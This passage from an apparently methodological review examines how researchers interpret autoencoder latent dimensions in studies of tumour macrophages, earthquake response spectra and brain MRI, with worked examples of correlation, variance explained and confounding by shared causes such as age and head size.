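### Macrophages

In *Deep Generative Model of Macrophage Immune Response for Hepato-intestinal Tumor Therapy Optimization*, Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2026) make a much stronger claim from similar evidence. They combined RNA data from 1.2 million single cells, stained tissue images and clinical records from 2,847 patients across five types of digestive cancer, though not every patient had all three kinds of data. A VAE compressed these data into 64 latent dimensions, which a larger model used to predict responses to immunotherapy.

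Macrophages are immune cells that can attack a tumour (the M1 state) or protect it (the M2 state). The first latent dimension, $z_1$, correlated at 0.72 with an M1 score and at −0.68 with an M2 score. The third, $z_3$, correlated at 0.82 with infiltration by CD8+ T cells, which kill tumour cells. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the dimensions are disentangled and that there is "no ambiguity as to what they represent".

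A correlation of 0.72 means that $z_1$ accounts for only about half of the variance in the M1 score ($0.72^2 = 0.52$). If both are normally distributed, about 15% of patients whose $z_1$ is one standard deviation above average have a below-average M1 score. The corresponding shares of variance are 46% for the M2 score and 67% for T cells.

Disentanglement also depends on the correlations between the other pairs, such as $z_1$ and T cells. Suppose the M1 score and T cell infiltration correlate at 0.7 because both are higher in inflamed tumours. Then a dimension that correlates at 0.72 with the M1 score could correlate with T cell infiltration at anything from about 0.01 to almost 1. At the upper end, "T cell infiltration" would be the better name for $z_1$.

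Zhou and colleagues add that the network found these dimensions without explicit supervision. No term in the loss links $z_1$ directly to the M1 score, but the design favours such a dimension. The encoder scores each macrophage on a scale from M2 to M1 and uses the score to set the cell's weight. The loss also includes treatment response and survival, and patients with a high ratio of M2 to M1 responded less often. The standard markers of both macrophage states and of T cells are among the network's inputs, so they provide no independent check.

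The name given to $z_1$ matters because Zhou and colleagues use it to time treatment. They look for periods when the model predicts that $z_1$ will move more than 0.3 towards M1 within four weeks. Patients who started immunotherapy in such a period responded more often (42.8% compared with 21.4%). This difference supports using $z_1$ to predict response, but it does not support the interpretation of $z_1$, because a correlation across patients does not show that $z_1$ follows the M1 score within one patient over time. Zhou and colleagues are more careful in their discussion, where they write that much is still unknown about the biology behind the latent representations.

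### Earthquakes

Wright and Fayaz (2026), in *Structured generative modelling of earthquake response spectra with hierarchical latent variables*, trained a VAE to compress each response spectrum into two latent dimensions, $z_0$ and $z_1$, and to align these dimensions with physical variables. Their data are response spectra from 14,908 recordings of 553 earthquakes. Each spectrum gives the peak acceleration that the shaking would cause in simple structures with 91 different vibration periods.

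Two extra terms in the loss shape the code. One pulls together the codes of earthquakes with similar magnitude and depth and pushes dissimilar ones apart. The other does the same for recordings of a single earthquake, based on distance from the fault and soil stiffness. The encoder never receives these four variables, so it must infer them from the spectrum.

| Variable | $z_0$, all recordings | $z_1$, all recordings | $z_0$, within earthquakes | $z_1$, within earthquakes |
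|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | −0.46 | 0.88 | – | – |
| Depth | −0.27 | −0.21 | – | – |
| Distance | 0.56 | −0.17 | 0.56 | −0.42 |
| Soil stiffness | 0.21 | −0.31 | 0.11 | −0.27 |
| Peak ground acceleration (log) | −0.88 | 0.81 | −0.75 | 0.48 |

The correlation of 0.88 with magnitude mainly shows that the extra loss term worked. Wright and Fayaz interpret it this way too, calling the alignment reassuring given the loss terms. The correlation would be a discovery about earthquake spectra only if a network trained without the extra term also produced it. Computing it on the test earthquakes alone would show whether the encoder can infer the magnitude of new earthquakes.

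*An Explainable Framework for the Relationship between Dementia and Metabolism Patterns* shows that a latent dimension's correlations can depend heavily on training. It adds a term based on Pearson correlation to the loss of a VAE trained on scans of brain metabolism. When this term has too little weight, the resulting patterns do not correlate with dementia. With a suitable weight, one latent dimension correlates positively with cognitive decline, as measured by a standard test, and negatively with average metabolism.

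The weak correlations in the earthquake table are more informative than the strong one. Depth was in the same loss term as magnitude, but its correlation with each latent dimension is at most 0.27 in absolute value. Wright and Fayaz suggest that the effect of depth on the spectrum may be too subtle. However, when they predicted depth from the code with random forests (averages of many decision trees), shuffling either latent dimension greatly increased the error, so the relationship may be nonlinear. But all recordings of an earthquake share one depth, so the forests could also have memorised where each earthquake lies in the code. Testing the forests on earthquakes left out of training would distinguish these explanations.

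Peak ground acceleration is essentially a raw input, because it is the spectrum's value at a period of zero. Its squared correlations with $z_0$ and $z_1$ add up to 1.42. If the two dimensions were uncorrelated, this sum could not exceed 1, so $z_0$ and $z_1$ must be correlated. Together with the figures for magnitude, this puts their correlation between about −0.42 and −0.83. An analyst who treated the two columns as separate contributions would count much of the same variation twice.

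### Brain regions

Gorriz, Segovia and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Space Projections and Atlases, a Cautionary Tale in Deep Neuroimaging*, used MRI maps of grey matter from 818 people. Of these, 229 were healthy, 188 had Alzheimer's disease, and 401 had mild cognitive impairment, including 149 who later developed Alzheimer's. They trained a separate autoencoder for each comparison between diagnoses. The code still had about 311,000 values per scan, so they reduced it to a few components. They then correlated each component with the average grey matter in 116 brain atlas regions, calculated from the same images.

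Latent-Regional Correlation Profiling adds a classification test because, with 300 scans, a correlation of 0.11 is statistically significant even though it explains only about 1% of the variance. A component-region pair passes if it separates the diagnoses better than chance after a correction for overfitting.

In the comparison of healthy people with Alzheimer's patients, all 116 regions passed with each of the first two principal components of the code, but none did with the third. This is weak evidence about individual regions. If the classifier receives both the component and the region's value, a component that separates the diagnoses on its own could make any region pass, even one whose values were replaced with random numbers. The result does support the weaker conclusion that the code contains information about the diagnosis.

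With partial least squares, which uses the diagnoses to construct the components, all 116 regions passed in every comparison. Gorriz and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. When they compared healthy people with those whose impairment remained mild, no region passed with principal components. With t-SNE, a nonlinear method for drawing maps of data, 1 to 11 regions passed per component, with an average of 7. At a 5% false positive rate, about 6 of 116 regions would pass by chance. The correlations also depend on arbitrary axes, because t-SNE uses only the distances between points.

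They also computed the correlations separately for each diagnosis, reasoning that a difference would show that the encoder emphasises different regions in different groups. But the same encoder processes both groups, and even with a fixed linear encoder, the covariances $\Sigma w$ differ between groups if $\Sigma$ does, for example because Alzheimer's disease makes certain regions shrink together.

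Gorriz and colleagues warn that noise, overfitting and correlations between neighbouring parts of the brain can create apparent structure, and that a convincing colour map does not count as validation.

### Shared causes

A further explanation for a strong correlation is that something else affects both the named feature and the other inputs that determine the latent dimension. For a measured shared cause $c$, an analyst can compute the partial correlation, which removes the linear effect of $c$ from both variables:

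$$r_{xz\cdot c} = \frac{r_{xz} - r_{xc}\,r_{zc}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xc}^2)(1-r_{zc}^2)}}.$$

Suppose a brain region's volume and a latent dimension have a correlation of 0.5, and each has a correlation of 0.7 with head size. Their partial correlation controlling for head size is $(0.5 - 0.49)/0.51 = 0.02$, so head size accounts for nearly all of the association.

| Study | Possible shared causes | What the researchers did | Further check |
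|---|---|---|---|
| Donovan-Maiye and colleagues | Dye uptake, imaging session, cell division | Discussed all three as sources of variation in DNA brightness | Correlations within one session, among cells that are not dividing |
| Zhou and colleagues | Cancer type, hospital, missing data types | Pooled the five cancers | Correlations within each cancer, among patients with complete data |
| Wright and Fayaz | Magnitude, choice of recording stations | Computed correlations within earthquakes | Comparison of stations with similar soil |
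| Gorriz and colleagues | Age, head size, sex, scan quality | Compared average ages and excluded poor scans | Partial correlations across individuals |

In the cell-shape study, one latent dimension correlates with the total brightness of the DNA dye. Brightness rises when a cell copies its DNA, but it also varies with how much dye the cell absorbs. The decoder check confirms that changing the dimension makes the generated nuclei brighter, but it cannot show whether the dimension reflects the amount of DNA. The dimension may partly reflect how the cells were measured, as can happen with sequencing depth in gene expression data.

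Computing correlations within each earthquake is the best adjustment in these four studies. Magnitude is the same for every recording of an earthquake, so it cannot create a correlation within one. For $z_1$, the correlation with distance strengthens from −0.17 overall to −0.42 within earthquakes, probably because distant stations mostly record large earthquakes. Greater distance lowers $z_1$ and greater magnitude raises it, so the two effects partly cancel in the pooled data.

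In the brain study, Gorriz and colleagues found no significant age differences between the groups they compared and concluded that age was unlikely to be a confounder. Similar average ages help to rule out age as the reason for a difference between diagnoses. But age could still produce correlations between the components and the brain regions, because ages varied within each group, with standard deviations of 5 to 7.5 years, and ageing can shrink many regions at once. The age match also depended on which people the researchers selected. In the full sample, those who later developed Alzheimer's were on average two years younger than the healthy group, a difference of about three standard errors.

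Head size is a similar concern, because the preprocessing preserved the volume of each region. Gorriz and colleagues excluded people with extreme head sizes but describe no adjustment for the remaining variation. Men have larger heads on average, and they made up 52% of the healthy group but 65% of those who later developed Alzheimer's. An adjustment should use the volume inside the skull, because adjusting for total grey matter would also remove some of the shrinkage that the disease causes.

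Researchers can also remove the effects of known causes before training. *Explaining deep learning-based representations of resting state functional connectivity data*, which studies autism, first corrects the connections between 264 brain regions for scanning site, age and gender. A nonlinear network may still encode site differences that the correction missed. Trying to predict the site from the latent code would reveal them.

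*Nonlinear latent representations of high-dimensional task-fMRI data* adds age and sex to the training loss, then tests how strongly the latent dimensions relate to cognitive and clinical variables. These tests need to adjust for age and sex. If a latent dimension has a correlation of 0.7 with age, and a memory score has a correlation of −0.5 with age, age alone would give the dimension and the score a correlation of −0.35.
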